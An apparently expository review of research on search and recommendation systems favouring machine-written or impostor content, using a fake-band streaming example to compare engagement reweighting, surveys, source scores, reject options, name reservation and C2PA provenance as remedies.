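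Ranking models may favour machine-written text because their encoders usually learn to fill in missing words before they learn to match queries. A proof under simplifying assumptions shows that the two tasks push the numbers representing a document in related directions, so a change that makes a text easier to predict also raises its relevance score.

Wang and colleagues estimated how perplexity affects a retriever's score by predicting each document's perplexity from whether a machine had written it, then relating the predicted perplexity to the score. They found a statistically significant negative effect in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection. This method assumes that machine rewriting changes the score only through perplexity. If rewriting also makes the wording more specific, for example, the estimate would wrongly include any effect of that change on the score.

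Their proposed correction is

corrected score = s − βP

where P is the document's perplexity and β is its estimated effect on the score. Since β is usually negative, the correction raises less predictable documents. For ANCE, it reduced the gap from −34% to −2% in a biomedical collection, but changed it from −21% to +35% in a general one, so human text gained a larger advantage than machine text had before. The correction usually cost less than two points of accuracy.

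Later results suggest that perplexity is at most a small part of the explanation. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, checked whether retrievers gave the more predictable (lower-perplexity) version in each pair a higher score. The retrievers did so about half the time, as expected by chance, and one version of Contriever did so only 42% of the time on SciFact. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with each retriever's own encoder, and these measurements may be unreliable because the encoders had been trained for search.

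In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that perplexity, measured with a separate language model, accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in scores across 57.6 million query-document pairs. Most of the variation presumably comes from what the documents are about, so perplexity could still explain a difference in scores between two texts with the same meaning.

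### What retrievers learn from their training data

Both 2026 papers trace the preference mainly to training data, especially MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people have labelled as relevant. Xion and Nejdl found that a version of Contriever trained without such labels favoured SciFact's originals, with a gap of +20%. After the model was trained on MS MARCO, the gap was −25.5%, the figure Dai and colleagues had reported.

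Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 of the 16 datasets in Cocktail, a benchmark from Dai and colleagues. All five retrievers that relied on relevance labels favoured machine text in every dataset, while the other eight gave mixed results. The size of the preference varied widely. Machine text's share of the top five places, weighted by rank, exceeded human text's by about 2 percentage points on one dataset of general questions and by 13 to 34 points on one about COVID-19.

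Huang and colleagues then trained three of the label-free retrievers on MS MARCO. The retrievers' preference moved towards machine text in 34 of 42 comparisons. In the other eight, the retriever had already favoured machine text, and training weakened the preference. Xion and Nejdl's results include similar cases, such as the retriever E5, whose gap on SciFact shrank from −117% to −38%. Training on MS MARCO therefore doesn't always increase the preference for machine text, but retrievers trained on it usually end up with one.

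Other training data can have the opposite effect. When Xion and Nejdl trained four retrievers on NQ320K's human texts, all four favoured the originals in that collection. Contriever's gap was +96%, but it was −50% when they trained it on the machine rewrites instead.

Huang and colleagues explain this by a coincidence of style. Passages labelled relevant in MS MARCO are more predictable than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to recognise the style of relevant passages will therefore give machine text extra points:

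score ≈ match in meaning + points for style

One experiment varied the irrelevant passages used to train a retriever. When these came from the wider collection, machine-written text led human-written text by 11 percentage points. When they came from passages labelled relevant to other queries, style was less useful for telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones, and the lead averaged 2 points. This second method also made the retriever less accurate, so developers may have to give up some search quality to reduce the preference for machine-written text.

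The preference for machine-written text can also be reduced without retraining. Huang and colleagues calculated the average difference between the encoder's numbers for machine and human texts, then removed that component from every page's numbers. This left between 10% and 67% of the original preference, depending on the retriever.

Results also depend on which model rewrites the text. In Wang and colleagues' data, the retriever coCondenser favoured Llama 2's rewrites of SciFact over the originals (a gap of −13%), but favoured the originals over GPT-4's rewrites (+5%). A preference measured on one model's text may therefore not apply to another's.

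### When a language model makes the choice

AI search and shopping assistants can have a language model compare the candidates directly. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five models to choose between a human-written and a machine-written description of each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and had six people judge each type of item for comparison.

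| Item | Writer of the machine description | Models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objects that the machine-written descriptions may have been better written than the human ones, especially those by amateurs. The human judges liked the machine-written product descriptions much less than the models did, which partly answers this objection, but six people are too few for a precise comparison.

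*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed Laurito's experiment to see whether models favour their own writing over that of other models. The average advantage was 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance, and the experiment couldn't reliably detect an advantage below about 3 points. If models prefer machine text in general, a faker doesn't need to know which model will do the ranking. But the University of Maryland's Smith School (2026) describes research suggesting that hiring models favour résumés they wrote themselves. The five models in Laurito's experiment are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

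The human choices matter more for a feed. If people really are less attracted to machine-written product descriptions, a system that maximises engagement could learn to rank them lower, even though a retriever trained on MS MARCO ranked them higher. None of these experiments tested whether engagement-based ranking has this effect.

### Adding synthetic pages in stages

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) examined how much machine-written text reaches users as it accumulates, which comparisons between pairs of texts don't show. The study started with ten web pages from Google for each of 1,000 queries, then added one machine-written page per query in each of 20 rounds. BM25 and a small language model each ranked the growing collection.

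The researchers did this with two kinds of page. For content-farm pages, a language model combined several of the originals into an article and included their key terms. For misleading pages, it wrote without the originals and replaced true details with false ones.

| Machine-written share of candidates | Content-farm pages in BM25's top ten | Content-farm pages in the language model's top ten | Misleading pages in BM25's top ten | Misleading pages in the language model's top ten |
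|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 14% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 24% | 0.01% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 19% | 0.09% |

Both rankers gave content-farm pages more than their share of the top places. When there were ten pages of each kind, the language model gave these machine-written pages about 7.6 of the top ten places, compared with 5 in an even split. But both rankers gave misleading pages less than their share, and the language model excluded nearly all of them. Machines wrote both the content-farm pages and the misleading pages, so machine authorship can't explain the difference.

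The content-farm pages may have ranked well because of their quality. Another language model rated 67% of them as correct, compared with 52% of the originals and 38% of the misleading pages. The key terms probably helped too. Answers based on the top results stayed about 70% accurate as content-farm pages filled more of those results, so a company that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed a problem.

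Content-farm pages need originals to copy, but they can stay online after the originals are gone. A newspaper that withdraws could therefore leave behind well-written summaries of its own articles. A song that imitates a band is harder to screen out than a misleading page, because it contains no false facts for a language model to detect.

### Removing the originals

Most of these experiments keep the originals available, so they test whether a machine-made item can outrank its original. They can't show whether it would outrank the best remaining genuine item, which is what matters once the original has been withdrawn.

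Dai and colleagues came closest to a removal experiment when they checked the quality of their rewrites by having each retriever search only the rewrites. With the originals present, ANCE ranked a relevant rewrite first for 24.7% of SciFact queries and a relevant original first for 15.3%. When it searched only the rewrites, it ranked a relevant one first for 41.0% of queries, so rewrites filled all the top places that the originals had held. This was almost inevitable, because most queries had only one relevant document, and its rewrite was the only relevant one left.

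A proper removal experiment would have the ranking system choose among an original, an imitation and several genuine alternatives for each query. Some queries would name the original's source and others only a topic. After the system ranked the candidates, researchers would delete the original and record whether the imitation or an alternative took its place. As a control, they would delete a different genuine item instead and measure how much the imitation gained.

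Part of this would take little computation. Like X's model, a neural retriever of this kind scores each item separately, so researchers who have saved complete rankings could look up which items ranked next, provided their collections contain genuine alternatives. A language model that compares candidates with each other might reorder the remaining ones after a removal, so researchers would have to run it again.

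Most of these studies don't measure engagement, which is harder to test. Researchers would have to show people the results, record what they choose, update the ranking from those choices and repeat this for several rounds. Some participants would see the candidates in random order for comparison. Another group would see labels on the imitations, to show how much engagement with them depends on people mistaking them for genuine work.

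## Changing what the system maximises

In the example of the missing band, the fake won the slot because its predicted engagement was 0.30 and the other real band's was 0.25. A platform could change that result by adding the item's value to the listener, v, to the score:

score = e + λv

The platform chooses λ, the weight on value. At λ = 0 the system ranks by engagement alone. Since v is 0.4 for the other band and −0.2 for the fake, the other band gets the slot if

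0.25 + 0.4λ > 0.30 − 0.2λ

This holds once λ exceeds about 0.083. At λ = 0.1, the band scores 0.29 and the fake 0.28. Such a small weight is enough only because the two had similar predicted engagement. If the fake's were 0.50, λ would have to exceed 0.42.

The new score reorders the candidate set, but no value of λ can restore the album, which is no longer in that set. The remedy also needs a genuine alternative to rank first. If the fake were the only candidate, it would score higher than an empty page until λ passed 1.5, which is 18 times the weight needed to put the other band first. Then a fixed rule against showing fakes is simpler than such a large λ.

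### Ratings from listeners who don't recognise the fake

A platform can't observe v, which assumes a listener who knows who made the track. It has to estimate v from something it can measure, and that estimate is another proxy. Suppose the service asks listeners to rate what they heard. Those who recognise the fake rate it −0.2, while those who think it's the band rate it 0.6, a little below the real album.

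| Listeners who take the fake for the band | Fake's average rating | λ needed to put the other band first |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | 0.083 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 75% or more | 0.4 or more | No λ is enough |

Above 75%, a larger λ only widens the fake's lead.

A survey could avoid this by telling respondents who made the track before asking them to rate it. The platform would only have to find out who made the sampled tracks, which staff might manage by hand. The companies and researchers who ran the trials below were addressing other problems, such as clickbait and political hostility, and none of them seems to have tried such a survey.

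### Asking users what they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how well Twitter's ranking matched what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking picked for each person, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

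The tweets the ranking picked expressed more anger than the newest ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall (0.06), but liked the ranked political tweets less (−0.18). Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted, though it was passable for tweets in general.

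The researchers then simulated a feed by ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person had said they wanted more like them, and keeping the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Milli and colleagues point out that the pool of tweets was small and half of it had been picked for engagement, so it may not have included civil posts from political opponents. When trusted sources withdraw, ranking by preference has the same problem, because it can only select from what is left.

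Large platforms can't survey everyone about everything, so they train a model on a sample of answers to predict the rest. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. The system modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

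This is good evidence that a survey term can improve an ordinary feed. Such a term would probably do little against the fake "Rattlesnake", which matched a King Gizzard fan's interests very well. Meta's survey model also uses the main ranking model's engagement predictions as inputs, so if those predictions are similar for a fake and the original, the survey model may score the two similarly as well.

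Such predictions are rough. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with 18 participants, mostly from seven large platforms. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Meta's model does better on its own measure. Of the videos it classified as matching someone's interests, 63% did, up from 48% under the earlier method.

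Another approach is to ask people what they want before showing them anything. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviewed participants about what they wanted to see, and they preferred posts from feeds based on those interviews to posts from the baseline feed. Most Canadians who had noticed AI-generated posts wanted fewer of them, and a fan could similarly say in an interview that they never want imitations. Fakes can't distort a preference that someone states before seeing them, but the system still has to recognise fakes to act on that preference.

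When a band withdraws its music, stated preferences should remain useful for listeners who just want some loud guitar music, since they can say which of the remaining bands they like. A fan of the missing band may want none of them, and a survey about items the system has already shown lets that fan say so only by rating everything badly.

### Scoring the source

A quality score for an item or its source doesn't depend on who is looking, so a fan who mistakes a fake for the band can't raise it. Facebook had a score like this for news publishers called "news ecosystem quality". According to the New York Times report quoted in Pixel Envy's *After the U.S. Election, Facebook Adjusted Its News Feed to Show News*, the score was secret and usually had little influence on the feed. Several days after the November 2020 US election, as false claims about the vote spread, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to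 increase the score's weight, which is λ in the example.

Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources* reports that traffic from Facebook rose for CNN, NPR and the *New York Times*, and fell for partisan sites such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats. Some employees asked to keep what they called the "nicer news feed". Facebook ended the boost in December and said it had always meant the change to be temporary.

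The size of the effect is less clear. Media Matters, an advocacy group, found in *Facebook reportedly tweaked its algorithm* that right-leaning pages kept their usual engagement in the 20 days after the election and still got more interactions than other pages. This doesn't contradict the traffic reports, because a right-leaning page can have a good quality score, and interest in the election may have offset any demotion. Bandy and Diakopoulos, cited in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, used browsing data from 1.3 million Americans and found that daily visits to low-quality publishers fell after the change, but their month-to-month traffic hardly did. The boost seems to have had the intended effect, though perhaps a small one.

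Facebook also tried to reward originality. In June 2020 it announced that it would rank original reporting higher (Facebook, 2020), and from January 2021 it reduced the distribution of articles with no new reporting or analysis. It later dropped the signal because it "did not have a significant effect on the news ecosystem". Its explanation leaves unclear whether the signal was wrong or had too little weight.

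A source score can still work after a newspaper leaves, since the remaining newspapers keep their scores and can outrank an unreliable site. Impostors are harder to deal with. Spotify displayed Jayilor's covers under King Gizzard's name, so a score attached to that name would have helped the covers. An impostor with a new account has no record, so the platform must choose a default score. If unknown artists got a v of 0 and the other band kept its 0.4, the band would get the slot once λ exceeded 0.125. But an honest new band would also start at 0 and would lose to established bands in the same way.

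Scores can measure provenance more directly. Cunningham and colleagues include scores for "inauthentic", "scraped" or "unoriginal" content among the quality measures platforms use. Such scores address a weakness of ranking by engagement, which can reward copied content. In 2019, Facebook found that people in Kosovo and Macedonia ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African American, Christian and Native American users, mainly by reposting content that had already done well elsewhere. After a source withdraws, though, the platform may have no original to compare against, as Spotify apparently found with Jayilor.

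### When Facebook lowered the weight of news

From 2021 Facebook went the other way and reduced the weight of news and political content in general, while also taking some measures against low-quality outlets. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* covers 40 national US news organisations and 21 large non-news pages, such as Walmart, Netflix and the NFL. The study estimates the average number of reactions, such as likes, that a post got from outlets of different quality:

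| Outlets | April 2020 to February 2021 | Late June 2023 to March 2024 | April to early December 2024 | December 2024 to mid-February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 4,896 | 677 | 1,345 | 2,163 |
| Medium quality | 1,485 | 524 | 560 | 1,487 |
| High quality | 1,896 | 395 | 337 | 528 |

From the first period to the second, reactions fell by 86% for low-quality outlets, 65% for medium-quality ones and 79% for high-quality ones. Reactions to non-news pages rose by 78% over roughly the same time. Facebook therefore reduced attention to unreliable news. However, the most reliable outlets lost almost as much, and posts about sport, shopping and entertainment gained.

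This is the expected result of penalising a whole category. If a fake news report scores 0.30 and a real one 0.25, subtracting 0.10 from both leaves the fake ahead and lets any non-news item scoring above 0.20 overtake them both. Such a penalty can reduce the number of fakes people see without improving their chance of getting the real report instead.

Meta announced the end of the policy in January 2025. The study's estimates don't clearly support its description of the rebound as confined to low- and medium-quality outlets. Reactions rose by 61% for low-quality outlets and 57% for high-quality ones, but only the increase for medium-quality outlets was statistically significant. High-quality outlets ended with 28% of their 2020 reactions, compared with 44% for low-quality outlets.

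The policy change probably didn't cause this difference. A high-quality post got 58% as many reactions as a low-quality one at the lowest point. The figure was already down at 25% during most of 2024, when the policy was still in force, and it was 24% in the last period. The presidential campaign is a more likely cause, because low-quality outlets had also done best around earlier elections. These averages are all uncertain, since each group has only about 13 outlets of very different sizes.

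### Whether people come back

A platform could also reward retention, meaning whether people keep using the service. A listener who feels cheated by a fake track may play it today but use the service less next month, so measuring retention over a long enough period could count against the fake.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases that support the general idea. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse and gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality terms. These users were seeing about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than other users. Platforms usually test a change for a week or two before launch, so in both cases a normal test would have favoured the worse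 feed.

Retention doesn't always conflict with engagement, though. When researchers gave some Facebook users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, their time on the platform fell by 20% over three months.

Waiting two years for each result isn't practical, so Meta has looked for something it can measure immediately. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked viewers how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicted whether people would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Asking whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests barely improved the model's accuracy.

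They then trained a model to predict p, the probability that a person would say they were likely to return, and changed the ranking score as follows:

- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus α
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β(0.38 − p)
- otherwise, leave the score alone

This resembles adding λv, but ignores middling predictions because they are unreliable. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. Reports of bad content fell by about 1.4% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using surveys in ranking improves retention. This test provides some, but a barely detectable gain over two weeks is weak evidence about long-term retention.

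Retention is likely to be a weak signal after a withdrawal. Fans may cancel their subscriptions because the band has left, whatever the service shows them in its place, and the service couldn't tell from its logs whether the fake had driven them away. To find out, it would have to show some fans the fake and others another real band at random, then wait to see how many in each group cancelled. Even that test would miss the harm to fans who never discover the deception, since they have no reason to leave over it. The fans of one band are also a tiny part of the audience, so even a large effect on them would hardly change the overall figures.

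### Adding candidates from outside the feed

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The study assigned 9,386 people to one of these methods or to the normal feeds. A browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items on each platform and reordered, removed or added posts.

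Across all five methods, political polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences.

Add News is the method most relevant to a demand gap because a platform short of reliable material can use it to bring some in from elsewhere, which reweighting the existing posts can't do. It inserted posts from 95 credible news sources on topics that matched the person's interests, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. It was one of only two methods that reduced polarization by a statistically significant amount on their own.

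But Add News lowered the index of users' experience by 0.068 standard deviations, a larger drop than the average for the five methods. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that news is often unpleasant, or that the added posts may have displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. More surprisingly, participants didn't score higher on questions about the news.

Adding candidates would help people who want news on a subject that few outlets on the platform cover, but it can't supply a newspaper or band that has refused to be on the platform. In Canada, Meta itself blocks the sources that this method would add.

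### Cost, user choice and who judges quality

Platforms have reason to worry that changing what their systems maximise will reduce usage. Facebook employees quoted in Deccan Herald said that earlier measures against misinformation and hate speech met resistance partly for that reason. People who have worked on large platforms argue in Lawfare that companies already look beyond engagement because they want their platforms to last. Both accounts can be true, since a company may accept a small loss of usage for the sake of quality but reject a larger one.

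How many plays a platform loses by replacing a fake depends mostly on how good the next item is. In the example, putting the other band first reduces plays from 30,000 to 25,000 per 100,000 requests, which is a sixth of the plays for one band's name but a negligible share of all listening. Across a whole feed, results from Meta, YouTube and X suggest that a better objective can even increase use, though the Facebook and Reddit results in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge show that it sometimes doesn't. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used survey predictions in ranking, so large companies can evidently afford the method. A small company may struggle to collect enough survey answers.

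The objection about user choice is that people show what they want by clicking, and a platform shouldn't overrule them. Estimating v for each listener individually answers this for those who knowingly enjoy AI imitations, because it raises the imitations' scores for them. The objection is much weaker for someone who clicked on a fake because it had the band's name on it, since that person was trying to choose the band.

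Platforms could instead let users set the objective. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method in which a language model labels the values that tweets express, and users decide how much weight each value gets. This wouldn't detect fakes, because a generated song can express the same values as the original. Few people change their settings anyway, so a platform's default will decide what most people see. On most platforms at the workshop, only a few percent of users used any ranking control besides following accounts. An internal Meta document found that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the option on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

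The hardest of the three questions is who judges quality. Facebook kept its publisher scores secret, and employees said executives had blocked some measures for fear of disproportionately hurting right-wing publishers. Platforms still influence the judgement when they survey users, because they choose the questions. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a company can try different wordings until an innocuous question supports a demotion it already wanted. The company could publish its questions and the weights it gives the answers, so that outsiders could at least debate them.

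Another option is to reward items that people with opposing views both like. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be higher quality. Rewarding such items makes it harder for one political side to control the score, but an imitation of a band can still fool both its conservative and liberal fans.

For impersonation, a platform can avoid most of this dispute by scoring provenance separately from quality. People will disagree about whether Breitbart is a good news source or King Gizzard a good band, but King Gizzard can say as a matter of fact whether it recorded a particular track, even after it has left the platform.

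## Adding rules: showing nothing, quality floors and proof of origin

Under a weighted score, a fake still gets the slot if its predicted engagement is high enough. A rule prevents this by excluding any item that breaks it, regardless of its predicted engagement. *F-DACE* (2026), a design for an AI agent that supports retail decisions, includes such a rule. If the estimates behind a recommendation disagree too much, the agent recommends nothing, however strong the average evidence is.

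In the example of the missing band, the result depends on what the rule tests:

| Rule | What gets the slot | Value to the listener |
|---|---|---|
| None | The fake | −0.2 |
| Show nothing with a predicted engagement below 0.40 | Nothing | 0 |
| Exclude impersonations | The other real band | 0.4 |
| Both rules | Nothing | 0 |

An engagement threshold can't replace the fake with the other band, because any threshold high enough to exclude the fake (at 0.30) also excludes the band (at 0.25). At best, it replaces a harmful result with an empty page. A rule that excludes impersonations still allows the other band to be shown, but it only works if the service can recognise them. A service that used both rules would have to lower its threshold to 0.25 or less to keep the band.

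### When to show nothing

Classification researchers call the choice to give no answer a reject option. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. In Chow's rule, the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and c for no answer. The system should answer only if its probability of being right is above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, as in an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), that probability has to be above 80%.

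Suppose a track appears under the missing band's name and the service doesn't know who made it. A genuine track is worth 0.8 to the listener, a fake −0.2 and an empty page 0. A fake is therefore worth 1.0 less than a genuine track, and an empty page 0.8 less. So c is 0.8, and the service should show the track if the chance that it's genuine is above 20%. If the service could show the other band instead, turning down a genuine track would lose the listener only 0.4, and the chance would have to be above 60%.

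The required probability also rises with the harm a fake does:

| Value of a fake | Probability needed if the alternative is an empty page | Probability needed if a genuine alternative is worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 20% | 60% |
| −0.8 | 50% | 75% |
| −8 | 91% | 95% |

A page that sells parents a useless medicine might have a value of −8. A single threshold for all subjects would be too strict for songs or too lax for medicines.

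Estimating the probability is harder than setting the threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. These are ambiguity, when the model can't determine the right answer from the information it has, and novelty, when an item is too different from the training data. A good imitation may trigger neither, because it resembles the band's earlier work and the model can be confidently wrong about it.

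But the service also knows that the band has left, so a new upload under the band's name is almost certainly somebody else's, whatever it sounds like. A filter could compare uploads with a list of departed artists before the ranking model scores anything. Hendrickx and colleagues call this a separated rejector, and point out that it can work with any existing model and makes the reason for withholding an item clear. Such a filter might have stopped Jayilor's covers from playing on King Gizzard's album page, provided it also ran when Spotify's software matched tracks to existing albums.

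### What an empty slot costs the platform

Out of 100,000 requests for the missing band, the fake gets 30,000 plays, the other band gets 25,000 and an empty page gets none. If an advertising-funded platform earned $0.002 per play, it would give up $10 by showing the other band instead of the fake, and $60 by showing nothing. A subscription service wouldn't lose money directly, but it might worry that empty pages make its catalogue look small.

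Advertising systems sometimes leave slots empty, even though they exist to make money. According to course slides from the University of Washington (2013), roughly half of search queries had no ads. Broder, Ciaramita and colleagues (2008) explain that irrelevant ads annoy people and bring in no money. They used more than 28,000 relevance judgements by human editors to test two ways of deciding when to show no ads: a simple threshold and a model that examines all the candidate ads together.

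An irrelevant ad earns a search engine little because few people click on it. In the slides' example, an online university offers $10 per click for the search "mba", but only 0.01% of people click, so each showing earns $0.001. A local university offers $0.50 per click and 4% of people click, so each showing earns $0.02. Vattikonda, Kodipaka and colleagues describe search engines as balancing this revenue against the damage that less relevant results do to users' experience.

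A service loses almost nothing by withholding an ad that nobody wants, but people do click on a convincing fake, and withholding it loses the service 30,000 plays. The commercial reasons for leaving ad slots empty therefore don't apply to impersonation, unless listeners find out and blame the service.

Users may tolerate a system that abstains better than platforms fear. In an experiment reported in *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023), participants judged a system that left uncertain items unlabelled to be as competent and trustworthy as one that labelled everything.

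A newer experiment complicates this. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions. An AI advised some participants on every decision and others only on randomly chosen ones. The advice was equally good in both groups. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement. People less confident in their expertise tended to accept less.

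The same split seems plausible in music search, although music search differs from financial advice. A devoted fan who knows the band has left might respect an empty page, while a casual listener might think the search had failed. Wolczynski and colleagues told participants that the AI advised selectively, so their results are about abstention with an explanation.

### Reserving the name of a band that has left

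When a band withdraws its music, a streaming service could keep the band's profile, stop anyone else from releasing music under its name, and display a notice such as "This band removed its albums in July 2025". If the band agreed, the notice could link to where the albums are available. The service could still recommend other bands below the notice, under a heading that makes clear they are alternatives.

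In the example, an empty page is worth 0 to the listener. A notice with a link to the album on Bandcamp could be worth 0.8, nearly as much as the album itself, to someone willing to buy it there. For people who want that particular band, the notice may be better than any substitute the service could offer.

The service would need to look for close variants of the departed band's name as well as reserve the exact one, since the second King Gizzard impostor called itself King Lizard Wizard. It would also need to keep a list of the band's song titles. Every song on the King Lizard Wizard account shared its title with a real one, so even a simple comparison of titles would have found the account. Audio matching would have been less useful, because it finds copies of a recording and these were new recordings.

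The filter should send matches to a person instead of blocking them automatically, because two honest bands can have similar names, many songs share a title, and lawful covers use the original's title. A cover credited to the act that performed it can stay, but it shouldn't appear as the band's track.

No major music service seems to both reserve an artist's name after they leave and post a public notice that they have left. Spotify's newer profile protection comes closest to reserving a name, but it relies on artists to object to releases, and a band that has left has little reason to keep checking. Spotify kept King Gizzard's profile after the band withdrew, and press reports don't mention a notice on it.

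Services in other fields already use parts of this idea. Netflix offers related titles when people search for a film it doesn't have. Google adds a note to search results when it has removed pages after a copyright complaint. Meta's message in Canada is the closest to a departure notice, but people see it only if they come across a blocked news link. A notice in search results would reach people who are looking for the missing source.

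The notice doesn't have to say that a band left in protest, which a service may not want to advertise. "Not available here" would be enough to make an impostor look suspicious.

### Quality floors

A quality floor is a minimum standard an item must meet to be shown. Setting one involves a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, the same one Hendrickx and colleagues describe for the reject option. A model that answers only the easiest questions is very accurate but rarely useful. Similarly, a search engine with a very high floor would show excellent pages for common queries and nothing for many others.

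These rules harm new and small sources most, because those sources haven't had time to prove themselves. Suppose 1,000 new artists join a service in a month and 50 of them are impostors. A rule that hides artists with fewer than 100 followers might stop 45 impostors but also hide 600 of the 950 honest newcomers, or about 13 honest artists for every impostor.

The service could limit this damage by applying the rule only where there is a demand gap. If ten new accounts have names like those of departed bands and nine are impostors, a strict check on those ten stops the nine and delays one honest artist. Other honest newcomers aren't affected. A search engine could similarly require better evidence only for rare queries about health or money, although the only honest page about a rare disease would then have to pass the same check.

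What the floor measures also matters. According to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026), Deezer announced in July that it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for several months. Deleting unplayed tracks removes a lot of mass-produced material, and probably some genuine songs that never found an audience, but it wouldn't remove a successful impostor. The fake "Rattlesnake" had more than 32,000 plays, so a floor based on popularity would let it through and stop many real bands.

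A quality floor based on listeners' ratings has the same weakness as a score based on them. In the earlier example, listeners who recognise the fake rate it −0.2 and those who are fooled rate it 0.6. If the floor is 0.1, the fake passes when more than 37.5% of raters mistake it for the band.

### Signed files and verified accounts

Proof of origin avoids judging quality at all. The main technical standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Its content credentials are signed records attached to a file, and they work roughly like this:

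1. Recording or editing software writes a list of statements about the file, such as who made it, when, and whether an AI tool was involved.
2. The software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key.
4. A service that receives the file checks the signature with the matching public key, then recalculates the hash to confirm that the file is unchanged.

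A valid credential proves that the holder of a certain key made these statements about this exact file. The statements can still be false, and King Lizard Wizard could have signed its songs with its own key. The service therefore needs to know which key belongs to the real band. King Gizzard could have given Spotify a key when it left or published one on its website. Spotify could then have refused any release under the band's name without the right signature, and the band wouldn't have had to monitor a service it had left.

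A missing credential is weak evidence that an ordinary upload isn't genuine, because most existing recordings don't have one and many websites strip such data from files when they process them. Requiring credentials for every upload would therefore hide a great deal of genuine work. It is much more reasonable to require them only for uploads under the names of artists who have left the service, because it expects almost no genuine uploads under those names.

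Credentials also prove a work's origin without proving that the uploader has permission to share it. If a fan uploads a signed King Gizzard album to Spotify, the signature is valid even though the band doesn't want the album there. Listeners would get the real music rather than a fake, but the upload would defeat the band's purpose in leaving.

Account verification is simpler. The platform confirms who runs an account and displays a badge, and the ranking system can use the result for everything the account posts. The badge is only as reliable as the check behind it, and one that an impostor can buy makes impersonation easier. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could pay for its "verified" checkmark without X properly confirming who they were.

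### How well AI detection works

Deezer uses software that looks for traces music generators leave in the audio. Wendel reported that in October 2026 the company was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and that these made up more than half of all deliveries on peak days. In April it was receiving 75,000 a day. Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, and it has tagged more than 14 million albums.

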